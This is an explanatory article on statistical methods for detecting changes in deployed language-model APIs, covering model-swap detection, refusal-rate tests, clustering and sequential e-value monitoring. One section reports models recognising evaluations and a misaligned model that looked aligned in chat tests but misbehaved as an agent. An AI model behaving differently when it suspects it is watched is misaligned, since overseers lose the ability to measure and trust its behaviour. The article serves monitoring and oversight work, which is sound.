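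Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, with another. The average p-value was between about 0.001 and 0.0001 for most swaps, and about 0.005 for the least detectable one. For four models they examined more closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time, and each check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. However, the procedure raises any p-value below 0.0001 to 0.0001 before combining the p-values, so it can't be used at stricter false-alarm rates. The experiments also covered only replacements of whole models, not smaller changes such as a few steps of fine-tuning.

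### When another model answers only some requests

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method for detecting providers that send only some requests to another model. The auditor prompts for short random strings, such as eight digits or 16 zeros and ones. Before contacting the suspect endpoint, the auditor collects answers from a trusted copy of the advertised model and from likely substitutes, and trains a classifier to distinguish them. An answer counts as a "tell" if the classifier assigns a very low probability to its having come from the advertised model. IRIS reports a swap when there are too many tells.

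How many requests this takes depends on how often the advertised model itself produces tells. Suppose the substitute produces one in half of its answers:

| Tell rate of the advertised model | Requests if 30% are swapped | Requests if 3% are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 153 |
| 5% | 40 | 2,500 |

These figures assume 90% power and, in the second row, a 5% false-alarm rate. In the first row, a single tell proves a swap, so detecting a share one-tenth as large takes only ten times as many requests. Zhang and colleagues call this the 1/ε regime, where ε is the share swapped. In the second row, the same reduction takes about 60 times as many requests. For still smaller shares, the increase for each tenfold reduction approaches 100-fold, the square of the reduction, as in the earlier calculation for count tables with few categories.

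The method that needs fewer requests requires strong evidence that the advertised model almost never produces a tell. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a test can use at most 166 requests if 10,000 reference answers contain no tells, and at most 50 if 3,000 reference answers contain none.

For their largest experiment, Zhang and colleagues therefore used a test that allows for some tells from the advertised model. They mixed real answers from 17 models in known proportions and sampled 80 at a time:

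| Share of requests swapped | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap reported | 2% | 11% | 30% | 67% | 85% | 96% |

These averages cover only 218 of the 272 pairs of models. Zhang and colleagues excluded the other 54 because the substitute produced too few extra tells. This was often because the two models were closely related, and a provider that wants to save money unnoticed might well choose a closely related substitute. The false-alarm rate averaged 1.7%, but it was above 5% for about one pair in 13 and reached 56% for one. An exact binomial test reduced the average to 0.65% but also reduced power at a 30% share from 85% to 78%.

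IRIS also uses a small pilot study to choose the probe and the number of requests in advance. This worked fairly well for complete swaps among six models of the Qwen3 family. With an average of nine requests, it reached the target accuracy for 87% of pairs, compared with 73% when every pair got the same number. For partial swaps, the budgets were too small. Zhang and colleagues aimed for 90% power at a 30% share, and the budgets based on the pilot averaged 112 requests. Actual power averaged 73%, and only 18% of pairs reached the target. They blame the small calibration samples, which had about 33 answers per pair.

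### Detecting a change without knowing its effect

None of these probes measures a behaviour that users care about. A single training step can break a tie without noticeably changing a conversation. In one case from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider had made a superficial change to the tokenizer.

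Differences in hardware or software can look like a new model. Zhang and colleagues compared providers that offered the same open-weight models and distinguished 14 of 15 pairs by their random strings. Two of these providers advertised the same model at the same 8-bit precision, yet their outputs were almost perfectly distinguishable. Miao and colleagues found that a change in settings can trigger their test even when the model hasn't changed, and that the test alone can't identify the cause.

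A probe can also miss a change that matters. If a provider puts a separate filter in front of the model to block harmful requests, refusals may rise sharply while the answer to "x" stays the same. A provider could also shorten answers at busy times without changing their first token.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* recommends using cheap probes to decide when to run more thorough tests. After an alarm, a monitor who cares about refusals still has to measure them, with batches as large as those calculated earlier for refusal rates. Because a probe can miss a rise in refusals, the monitor should also measure them at regular intervals, even without an alarm.

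## When responses are not independent draws from one distribution

The batch sizes for refusal rates are based on the assumption that every response is an independent draw and that both batches use the same mix of prompts. Live traffic rarely meets either condition. Someone monitoring a model can still test whether it has changed, but only after working out which parts of the data vary independently.

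### When users ask different questions

Suppose a model refuses 1% of ordinary prompts and 40% of sensitive ones, such as questions about drugs. If the share of sensitive prompts rises from 5% to 8%, the overall refusal rate rises from 2.95% to 4.12%, even though the model has not changed. With 10,000 responses per batch, z is about 4.5, and the two-proportion test detects a difference in more than 99% of such comparisons. The test is correct that the refusal rate changed, but it changed because users sent more sensitive prompts.

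A shift in the mix of prompts can also hide a real change in the model's behavior. If the model starts refusing 55% of sensitive prompts while their share falls from 5% to 3.5%, the overall refusal rate drops slightly, to 2.89%.

Sending the same probe set to both versions avoids the problem altogether. If only live traffic is available, the monitor can stratify, which means comparing the batches separately for each type of prompt:

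| | Reference: prompts | Reference: refused | New: prompts | New: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 95 (1%) | 9,200 | 92 (1%) |
| Sensitive | 500 | 200 (40%) | 800 | 320 (40%) |
| All | 10,000 | 295 (2.95%) | 10,000 | 412 (4.12%) |

The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test combines the comparisons. For each type of prompt, it subtracts the number of refusals expected if both versions refused equally often from the number in the new batch. It then adds up the differences and divides the sum by its standard deviation. Here the expected numbers are 92 and 320, so the result is zero.

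Reweighting instead gives a single corrected rate. Applying the old shares to the new refusal rates gives 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%, the same as before. Reweighting works badly if a type of prompt has become rare, because a few responses then carry a large weight, and it is impossible if the type has disappeared.

Stratifying also makes the comparison better at detecting shifts. In this example, about a quarter of the variance of the overall refusal rate comes from chance variation in the number of sensitive prompts, and comparing within strata removes that part.

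Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the mix of problems affects confidence intervals on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. Qiu sorted the problems into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each sample used problems from only 12 of the combinations, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the score for the whole pool 58% of the time. With the mix held fixed, they contained it 99% of the time.

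These repairs correct only for shifts among the prompt types that have been defined. If sensitive prompts shift from medicines to explosives, the refusal rate among sensitive prompts can rise with no change in the model. The type must also be assigned from the prompt alone. If a program labels a prompt as sensitive partly because the model refused it, a change in the model's refusals will also change which prompts are counted as sensitive.

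### How much real prompts change

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this with WildChat, a collection of a million real prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They made 192 comparisons of prompts across 12 periods of roughly a month, groups of users (early or late adopters, light or heavy users) and nine places.

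Their main measure of similarity was MAUVE, which compares how two collections of texts spread over regions of an embedding space. A score of 1 means the collections look alike, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap.

Seegmiller and Preum also fine-tuned small models on one set of prompts and tested them on another. GPT-4o judged whether each model's answers were better than those of a model trained on prompts from the same source as the test questions.

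| Difference between the two sets | Average MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The abstract describes these results as large performance drops, with a "73% average loss". That figure is the average share of head-to-head comparisons lost, not a 73% decline in answer quality. The losses also correspond poorly to the size of the measured shift. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different months, yet the models lost twice as often in the comparisons across user groups. The design may partly explain this, because in the comparisons over time the opponent was trained on data from the same early months as well as the later ones.

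For a monitor, the similarity scores matter more than the losses because the scores describe the prompts that one service received. These prompts changed between periods far more than random sampling would explain. Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of prompts and report that later prompts tended to be longer and to include more instructions about format. The score for place may exaggerate the difference in what people ask, because the study was meant to include only English prompts but one of its examples from Paris is in French.

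### Probes that a model recognises as tests

A fixed probe set keeps the mix constant, but the model may respond differently to probes than to real requests. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

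Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic looked for such changes using readings from inside the model. These readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

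Kaplan checked whether the probes used to measure drift had this problem. Two language models rated how much each probe looked like a test, and answers to the most test-like probes drifted no less than answers to the rest. Kaplan considers this reassuring but not conclusive. One reason for caution is an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues that Kaplan cites. Safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look aligned in chat tests, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent.

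If a model recognises test prompts at a constant rate, the false-alarm rate doesn't rise, but the test can miss changes that affect only real users. A change in the recognition rate can also cause an alarm. Suppose a model refuses 60% of sensitive prompts when it suspects a test and 40% otherwise. If it starts to recognise 90% of the probes instead of 40%, its refusal rate on them rises from 48% to 58%, even though real users see no change. A monitor with access to past traffic can reduce this risk by replaying real prompts alongside the written probes. Comparing the results from both sets with stratified live traffic would show whether they still agree.

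### Many answers to the same prompt

Asking each prompt many times is cheap, but the answers to one prompt resemble one another. Record each response as 1 if it is a refusal and 0 if it isn't, and let σ² be the variance of a single response. Let ρ be the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. The average of m responses to one prompt then has variance

[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

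The first term in the brackets on the left comes from the m responses, and the second comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of distinct responses. If the responses were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect.

For refusals, ρ is the variance of the refusal rate across prompts, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall refusal rate. In the earlier example, where 5% of prompts are sensitive and the rest are ordinary, ρ = 0.25.

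The earlier rise in refusals from 3.0% to 3.6%, with 10,000 responses per batch, gave z = 2.4. Suppose each batch used 500 fresh prompts with 20 responses each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the true standard error is √6.7 ≈ 2.6 times the formula's. The corrected z is 0.9, and the p-value rises from 0.018 to about 0.36. With this design, a 5% test that ignores the clustering will raise a false alarm 45% of the time when the refusal rate hasn't changed.

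The 10,000 responses are equivalent to about 1,490 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of responses to the same 500 prompts would be equivalent to only 500/0.3, or about 1,670, so the monitor needs more prompts rather than more responses per prompt.

Reusing the same prompts in both batches also solves the problem. A prompt that tends to produce refusals raises the count in both batches equally, so its effect cancels in the difference. Only the random variation among answers to a given prompt remains, with variance (1 − ρ)σ² per response. The factor of 6.7 therefore becomes 0.7, and the corrected z is 2.8, slightly higher than the original 2.4.

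This cancellation is complete when testing whether the model has changed on those 500 prompts. A claim about prompts in general is harder to support, because an update may raise refusals on some prompts and lower them on others, and the 500 may happen to include more of the first kind. To allow for this, the monitor can calculate one difference per prompt and treat the 500 differences as the data.

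Clustering distorts tests that count matching pairs much more. Suppose each batch uses its own 500 prompts with 20 answers each, two answers to the same prompt match 5% of the time, and answers to different prompts never match. Each batch then has about 4,750 matching pairs, and no answers match across batches. Plunkett and Park's T is 97 even though the model has not changed. Tests of free text should therefore use the same prompts in both batches and compare only answers to the same prompt, as Gao and colleagues do.

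### Reshuffling whole clusters

The permutation test remains valid if it reshuffles the right units. When each batch has its own prompts, the monitor should move each prompt and all its answers between batches together. When both batches use the same prompts and the answers to each prompt are independent, the monitor can reshuffle the batch labels within each prompt. If one person sends many requests, or one conversation supplies many turns, the unit to reshuffle is the person or the conversation.

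Reshuffling large units leaves few possible arrangements. With three users in each batch, the six users can be split into two batches in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1, even if every response changed.

A few heavy users can greatly increase the design effect. When clusters differ in size, m in the design effect becomes Σm²/Σm, the average size of the cluster containing a randomly chosen response. Suppose half of 10,000 responses go to 5,000 people who each sent one prompt, and the other half go to 50 people who each sent 100. The average person sent about two prompts, but Σm²/Σm is 50.5, so even a correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of 3.5. Seegmiller and Preum found that heavy users in WildChat often reused the same template, which is a reason to expect such correlations.

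Qiu tested the design effect on real benchmark results. GSM-Symbolic contains many versions of the same school mathematics problems, made by changing the names and numbers in a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from it and scored a small open model on them:

| Templates × versions of each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Usual 95% intervals containing the pool's score |
|---|---|---|
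| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% |

The intervals had about the same width in every row, so the user could not have noticed the problem from the usual output. The correlation between versions of one template was about 0.74. At that correlation, the simple formula predicts that the last standard deviation will be 2.8 times the first, but the actual ratio was 3.5. It was higher because the 100 × 1 samples included a large share of the available templates, which made these samples unusually consistent. Once Qiu allowed for this, the prediction was almost exact.

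Resampling whole clusters helped less when there were few clusters. With ten templates, intervals from this method contained the pool's score 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the figure was 53% for samples from two repositories and 0% for samples from one, because the variation between repositories can't be estimated from just one. Qiu instead estimated ρ from earlier data and widened the usual intervals accordingly, which restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated samples. These figures are for one attempt per problem. When the score allowed 16 attempts, the corrected intervals were still too narrow. A monitor with only a few users or conversations per batch could likewise estimate ρ from old batches.

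Besides shared prompts, the choice of judge and the wording of the instructions can make standard errors too small. These choices affect all items at once, so adding items doesn't reduce the error they cause. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, for this reason, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones in two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology. In the safety application, differences between three judges accounted for 44% of the variance, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%.

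As with other faults in a judge, much of this error cancels when the same judge treats both versions alike. Messing's correction therefore matters more for reporting a refusal rate than for detecting whether it has changed.

### Words from the same response

Words within a response are clustered too. An answer about locks is likely to use the word "lock" several times, while most other answers never use it. DELVE, the word-frequency test by Cai and colleagues, allows for this clustering but compares only the average word frequencies of the particular responses collected. If an unchanged model varies its subject at random, two batches will contain different subjects and their averages will differ slightly. DELVE can detect that difference, and the monitor will then report a change in the model when there was none.

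The size of the effect follows from a result by Cai and colleagues. They prove that the expected value of DELVE's numerator, before division by its standard deviation, is a weighted squared distance between the two batches' average lists. When each batch has n responses of N words, the expected value is nN/2 times the squared distance.

Let w be the probability that two words drawn from the same response's list match, and let b be the same probability for two different responses. If the lists vary at random around a common one, the squared distance between two batch averages is 2(w − b)/n on average. Multiplying by nN/2 gives

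N(w − b)

The number of responses cancels out because a larger batch brings the averages closer together but makes DELVE more sensitive at the same rate. Longer responses raise the statistic in proportion to their length. The statistic's standard deviation is about √(2b), so the score rises by N(w − b)/√(2b) on average.

For example, take 10,000 equally common words, so that b is 0.0001, and suppose w is 0.0003. If the variation between responses is spread over many words, the false-alarm rates at a nominal 5% are:

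| Words per response | Average score, no change in the model | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3 | 9% |
| 50 | 0.7 | 18% |
| 100 | 1.4 | 41% |
| 200 | 2.8 | 87% |

For 100-word responses, the clustering in this example gives a ρ of about 0.0002 and a design effect of 1.02, which would make no practical difference to a test of one word. But DELVE adds up that extra 2% over 10,000 words, and the total exceeds the statistic's standard deviation.

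Reshuffling whole responses fixes this, provided the responses are independent. The two batches in each reshuffled pair also differ in subject by chance, which raises the cut-off from 1.64 to about 3.1 for 100-word responses in this example. If each prompt has several responses, the monitor has to reshuffle at the level of prompts, as before.

The statistic can also be changed to count matches only between words from different responses. The excess comes from comparing a response with itself, so without those comparisons the statistic averages zero when the model hasn't changed. The MMD tests for free text already do this when they leave out each answer's pairing with itself.

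### Busy servers and stored answers

The rounding errors that help create tied prompts can also change whether a model refuses, because they vary with the other requests on the server. Servers process requests in groups, which engineers also call batches, though these are unrelated to the batches that a monitor compares. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* cites a 2025 post by He and the company Thinking Machines Lab for the explanation. Most of the low-level routines that run a model give identical results when they process an identical group of requests, but a customer's request is processed with a different group each time.

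The size of the group matters because it can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the result depends on that order. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. If a rounding difference changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, everything after that token may differ too.

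*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how the server's grouping of requests affects refusals at temperature zero. In an initial study of three small models, changing the grouping changed 0.51% of the labels on responses to safety prompts and 0.14% of those on responses to ordinary questions. Kadadekar read 63 of the changed responses and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the automatic scorer had misclassified. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

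Kadadekar then took 55 cases that had looked sensitive to grouping and ran each one twice on the same hardware. With the standard version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, 22 of the 55 labels flipped. With a setting that makes each result independent of the rest of the group, no labels flipped and no text changed. This is good evidence about the cause, but it doesn't show much about how common such flips are, because Kadadekar chose the cases for their instability.

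A separate experiment varied which other requests were in the group and found no overall effect on refusals. But it could only detect a shift of about 4.7 percentage points or more, and Kadadekar could confirm in only 22% of cases that the requests had run together.

McNemar's test assumes that an unchanged model is as likely to gain a refusal as to lose one. Across 15 models, Kadadekar counted 159 changes from answering to refusing and 81 the other way. In the experiment on the make-up of the group, 28 of 31 flips went towards the unsafe answer. These counts include related cases and automatic scoring errors, so they don't prove a bias, but they do show that a monitor shouldn't take it for granted that both directions are equally likely when the two batches come from servers under different loads.

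Serving conditions are hard to deal with because they can affect a whole batch at once. Suppose the load at the time of collection makes a batch's refusal rate vary around an average of 3%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points (an invented figure). With 10,000 responses per batch, chance variation is larger than this, and a nominal 5% test raises false alarms about 9% of the time. With a million responses per batch, it raises them 74% of the time. More responses reduce the chance variation but not the effect of the load, and reshuffling individual responses doesn't help either.

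If both versions are still available, the best fix is to alternate probes between them over the same hours. Otherwise, the monitor can spread each batch over several days and reshuffle whole days, as long as conditions on different days are roughly independent. A test at the 5% level needs at least four days per batch, which allow 70 arrangements and a smallest two-sided p-value of 2/70, or 0.029. Spreading out the collection should work well when conditions fluctuate around a steady level. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports this pattern for GPT-4.1, whose log-probabilities for the prompt "x" varied from request to request but stayed close to their averages over two weeks in August 2025.

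A useful check is to split the reference period into two batches and compare them, because any difference must come from chance or serving conditions. The difference between Kaplan's servers reached about 3 points. A company that runs its own model can also fix the order of calculation, as Kadadekar did. This removes the effect of other requests, but not the effect of a hardware change.

Some services also store answers and return a copy when the same prompt arrives again. Twenty copies of one answer carry only as much information as a single draw, so ρ is 1 and the design effect is 20. If the stored answers survive an update, the new batch will consist of old answers and the test can't detect the update. If the service clears its store between batches, the test can find a difference even if the model hasn't changed. A prompt that the model refuses half the time may show 20 refusals in one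 batch and none in the next, and reshuffling the answers within that prompt will make this look like overwhelming evidence of a change. Repeated long answers at a normal temperature suggest that the service is returning stored copies, since a model rarely writes the same long text twice.

Many providers store only the intermediate results of processing a prompt. The model still generates a new answer each time, so this storage doesn't produce copies of earlier answers.

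### What theory offers for dependent data

Responses can be independent without having the same distribution, and differences in distribution alone don't cause false alarms. Suppose a batch has 100 fixed prompts, of which the model always refuses 50 and never refuses the other 50. The number of refusals is 50 every time, whereas the number from 100 independent draws at a 50% refusal rate would have a standard deviation of 5. In general, fixed differences between prompts reduce the variance of a count, which is where the factor of 1 − ρ for reused prompts comes from. False alarms arise when those differences vary at random from batch to batch and several responses share them.

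DELVE's theory also covers this case, but it requires at least two words per response. If every response is a single word, the counts look the same whether all the responses share one list of word probabilities or each has its own, so we can't tell from the data how much chance variation to subtract.

The monitor can check for the problem in the earlier table by running DELVE with every response in the reference batch as its own group, as in the test on each author's abstracts. A significant result means that DELVE's normal cut-off may be unreliable for comparing batches. Cai and colleagues show that the smallest variation any test can detect in this setting is proportional to 1/(N√n), for n responses of average length N. Doubling the length of the responses therefore helps as much as collecting four times as many.

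The simplest model for observations that each depend on the one before is a Markov chain, in which the next category depends only on the current one. For example, an AI agent that reads or edits a file at each step, and repeats its previous type of action 90% of the time, will spend half its steps on each over a long run. The correlation between neighbouring steps is 0.8, and the variance of the share of editing steps is (1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 9 times what it would be if the steps were independent. A test that treats the steps as independent draws will raise false alarms about half the time at a nominal 5% level.

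Counting transitions instead of steps gives a valid test. In a Markov chain, the transitions out of a given category behave like independent draws, so they form an ordinary count table with one row per batch. The monitor calculates Pearson's chi-square for each starting category and adds the results. With k categories and large enough counts, the sum has k(k − 1) degrees of freedom.

This test can also detect changes that leave the overall shares the same. If an update makes the agent repeat its previous action 80% of the time instead of 90%, the agent still spends half its steps on editing in the long run, so no test of the shares can detect the change. But its switching rate rises from 10% to 20%, and about 200 steps from each version are enough to detect that with 80% power.

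Even a long record of a chain may miss changes in rarely visited states. If the agent enters some state once in a million steps, its behaviour there could change completely without affecting a record of 10,000 steps. The number of steps a test needs therefore depends on how long the chain takes to visit its rarer states, as well as on the number of states and the size of the change.

Transition tests suit sequences in which each step has few possible values, such as an agent's actions or the topics of successive turns in a conversation. Llama 3's vocabulary would require a table of about 16 billion possible transitions, and the table would still model text poorly because each token can depend on everything the model has written so far. Treating the whole response as one observation requires no assumption about how its words depend on one another.

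## Testing batch after batch and deciding which differences matter

A monitor who tests an unchanged model every day at a 5% false-alarm rate will get about 18 false alarms a year. The first is more likely than not to come within two weeks.

If the number of tests is known in advance, the Bonferroni correction is enough. For 365 tests in a year, an alarm then requires a p-value below 0.05/365, or about 0.00014, which keeps the probability of any false alarm during the year to at most 5%. Detecting a rise in refusals from 3.0% to 3.6% with 80% power then takes about 38,400 responses per batch, compared with 13,900 for a single test at the 5% limit. A rule that needs smaller batches is to keep the 5% limit for each test but wait for two alarms in a row. If every comparison uses fresh data, two false alarms in a row happen about once a year.

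Repeatedly adding new responses to one batch and retesting all of it is riskier. Ten such tests at the 5% level raise a false alarm about 19% of the time, and 100 tests about 37% of the time. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) calls this "sampling to a foregone conclusion", because someone who keeps checking will typically get a significant p-value eventually.

The 12-standard-deviation rule in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* probably makes false alarms rare, but their rate is unknown. For some distributions, a value falls 12 standard deviations above the mean once in 145 tests. At that rate, testing 189 endpoints daily would produce more than one false alarm a day on average.

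### Evidence as winnings

An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 when nothing has changed, so a large value is evidence of a change. Ramdas and Wang explain e-values as the money held by a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the hypothesis of no change. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so no strategy makes money on average.

Suppose a monitor sends the same prompts to both versions of a model and bets on each prompt whose label flips. As in McNemar's test, the assumption is that an unchanged model gains and loses refusals equally often. The monitor stakes half of the current wealth on a new refusal, so wealth is multiplied by 1.5 after a new refusal (+) and by 0.5 after a lost one (−):

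| Flip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | + | + | − | + | + | + | + | − | + | + | + | + | + |
| Wealth | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 14.4 | 21.6 |

The monitor reports a change when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the allowed false-alarm rate. For α = 0.05 the threshold is 20, which this run passes at the 13th flip. By Ville's inequality, if the model hasn't changed, the probability that wealth ever reaches the threshold is at most α, however often it is checked. A gambler who stops on reaching 20 is still playing a fair game, so the average final wealth is at most 1. If more than 5% of gamblers reached 20, their wealth alone would bring the average above 1.

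This freedom makes the test somewhat less sensitive. An ordinary one-sided test on 11 new refusals out of 13 flips gives a p-value of 0.011, whereas a wealth of 21.6 corresponds to a p-value of 1/21.6, or 0.046. But the smaller p-value is valid only if the number of flips was fixed at 13 in advance.

Stopping early can more than make up for the loss. If three-quarters of flips are new refusals, as in the earlier example of matched prompts, the wealth reaches 20 after about 24 flips on average. That takes about 2,000 prompts, compared with 2,600 for a fixed-size test with 80% power. Ramdas and Wang give a similar example with a coin that may land heads 60% of the time. With both error rates at 5%, a fixed-size test needs 280 tosses, while a sequential test that can also stop in favour of a fair coin needs about 139 on average.

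If only 60% of flips are new refusals, a gambler who always stakes half their money will end up losing, even though the model has changed. Ramdas and Wang therefore describe strategies that set each stake from past results. A monitor can also divide the initial money among several gamblers with different stakes, including some who bet on lost refusals, and add up their wealth.

A long quiet period makes a later change slower to detect. After 100 flips from an unchanged model, the half-stake gambler typically has less than a millionth of the original money. If the model then changes, the gambler needs about 130 more flips to reach 20. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection, which aims to limit false alarms while keeping the delay after a change short. One solution is to start a new gambler with 1 unit every day and raise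 an alarm when their combined wealth reaches 365. While nothing changes, the combined wealth on day t averages at most t, so the average wait for a false alarm is at least a year. A gambler who starts on the day of the change needs about 47 flips to reach 365 alone. *Who Drifted* cites work on methods of this kind, called e-detectors.

### Letting a network place the bets

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied betting to scores between 0 and 1, such as how toxic a reply is. Their test sends each prompt to both versions and scores the replies, giving b for the old version and b′ for the new one. It then multiplies the wealth by

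S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Here φ is a small neural network and ε is the tolerance, the size of difference the test should ignore. The network's output stays between −1/2 and 1/2, so the wealth can't become negative. After each batch, the researchers retrain the network on all the data so far to find the bets that would have made the most money. The game stays fair because each bet is on replies the network hasn't been trained on.

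Richter and colleagues tested the method with ε set to zero on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 1.1 7B. They fine-tuned each model on unsafe answers to remove its safety training, saving ten versions along the way. Perspective API, a tool for rating online comments, scored the toxicity of the replies. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts, often a few hundred, to detect more heavily altered versions. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% when both sets of replies came from the same original model.

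They also ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the growing data after every 25 prompts, up to 4,000. It raised false alarms in 8.3%, 0% and 8.3% of runs for the three models, compared with 4.2%, 0% and 0% for the betting test. With 24 runs per model, that is four false alarms against one, too few to show a difference between the tests. In theory, repeating the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test 160 times should produce many more false alarms. It probably didn't because both sets of replies answered the same prompts, which makes them more alike than the independent samples the test is designed for.

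### Fingerprints every few hours

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* describes Stability Monitor, a system that applies e-values to live APIs. It regularly collects a "fingerprint" of 800 short responses to a fixed set of prompts and converts each response to an embedding. For each prompt, it calculates the energy distance between the first fingerprint and the new one, which is twice the average distance between embeddings from different fingerprints, minus the average distance within each fingerprint. The system sums these distances over all prompts and computes a p-value by shuffling each prompt's responses between the two fingerprints. It combines the p-values so far into a running measure of evidence. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new reference.

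The researchers tested the method by changing a model on their own server. A different model family, a newer version, different serving software and 8-bit compression each triggered an alarm at the next fingerprint. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests. Each experiment had only a few fingerprints before the change, so the experiments provide little evidence about false alarms over months.

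Live monitoring of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is somewhat reassuring. In November 2025 the system reported no changes on Moonshot's own endpoint, while nearly every fingerprint from another provider, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm. In December it reported a change at a third provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

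### When every comparison shares one reference batch

Stability Monitor compares each new fingerprint with the same reference until it raises an alarm. The p-values are not independent, because an unusual reference makes every later batch look different.

When all batches are the same size and the reference batch's refusal rate matches the true rate exactly, each later test at the 5% level raises a false alarm only 0.6% of the time. If the reference is two standard errors off, each later test raises a false alarm 22% of the time until someone replaces the reference. The average over all possible references is still 5%, but the alarms come in clusters. Because of this clustering, waiting for two alarms in a row gives more than three false alarms a year instead of one.

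Multiplying e-values makes the problem worse. The product is valid only if each e-value averages at most 1 given all the earlier ones, and a shared reference breaks this condition. Suppose a monitor converts each day's z into the e-value e^(z − 1/2), which averages 1 when the model hasn't changed, and multiplies the results. If the reference's refusal count is more than 0.71 standard errors too low, the product grows without limit. This happens by chance 24% of the time, so the nominal 5% guarantee doesn't hold. A strategy that adapts its stakes would eventually raise a false alarm with almost any reference.

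Averaging is a safer way to merge e-values for the same hypothesis because, as Vovk and Wang point out, it works however the e-values depend on one another. For a stream with no fixed end, Ramdas and Wang give each e-value a weight chosen in advance, with the weights adding up to 1, and raise an alarm when the weighted sum reaches 1/α. But detection is slow because later e-values have small weights.

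*Behavioral Fingerprints* cites the general theory of e-values but doesn't specify how the system combines them, so it is unclear whether its guarantee holds when every batch is compared with the same reference. This matters little for the immediate detections, which needed only one comparison, but it matters for the detection that took 18 rounds. For a simple rate, comparing 18 batches with one reference the size of a single batch gives about as much information as 1.9 independent comparisons, and adding more batches can't raise that number above two.

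A reference batch 100 times as large as each new batch would remove most of the problem. In the example with multiplied e-values, the reference would then have to be off by about five standard errors to cause a runaway false alarm. If the old version is still available, the monitor can instead collect new responses from it for every comparison, as Richter and colleagues did.

### Differences too small to matter

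The better a test is at detecting changes, the more harmless ones it will report. With 1.8 million responses per batch, a monitor has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 3.00% to 3.05%, which is one extra refusal per 2,000 requests. Serving conditions alone can cause a difference of that size.

The remedy is to choose a tolerance before looking at the data and to report a confidence interval for the difference. The table uses a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points:

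| Responses per batch | Refusal rates | 90% interval for the rise (points) | Any change? | More than 0.5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0% to 3.3% | −1.0 to 1.6 | unclear | unclear |
| 10,000 | 3.0% to 3.6% | 0.2 to 1.0 | yes | unclear |
| 10,000 | 3.0% to 4.2% | 0.8 to 1.6 | yes | yes |
| 1,000,000 | 3.00% to 3.05% | 0.01 to 0.09 | yes | no |

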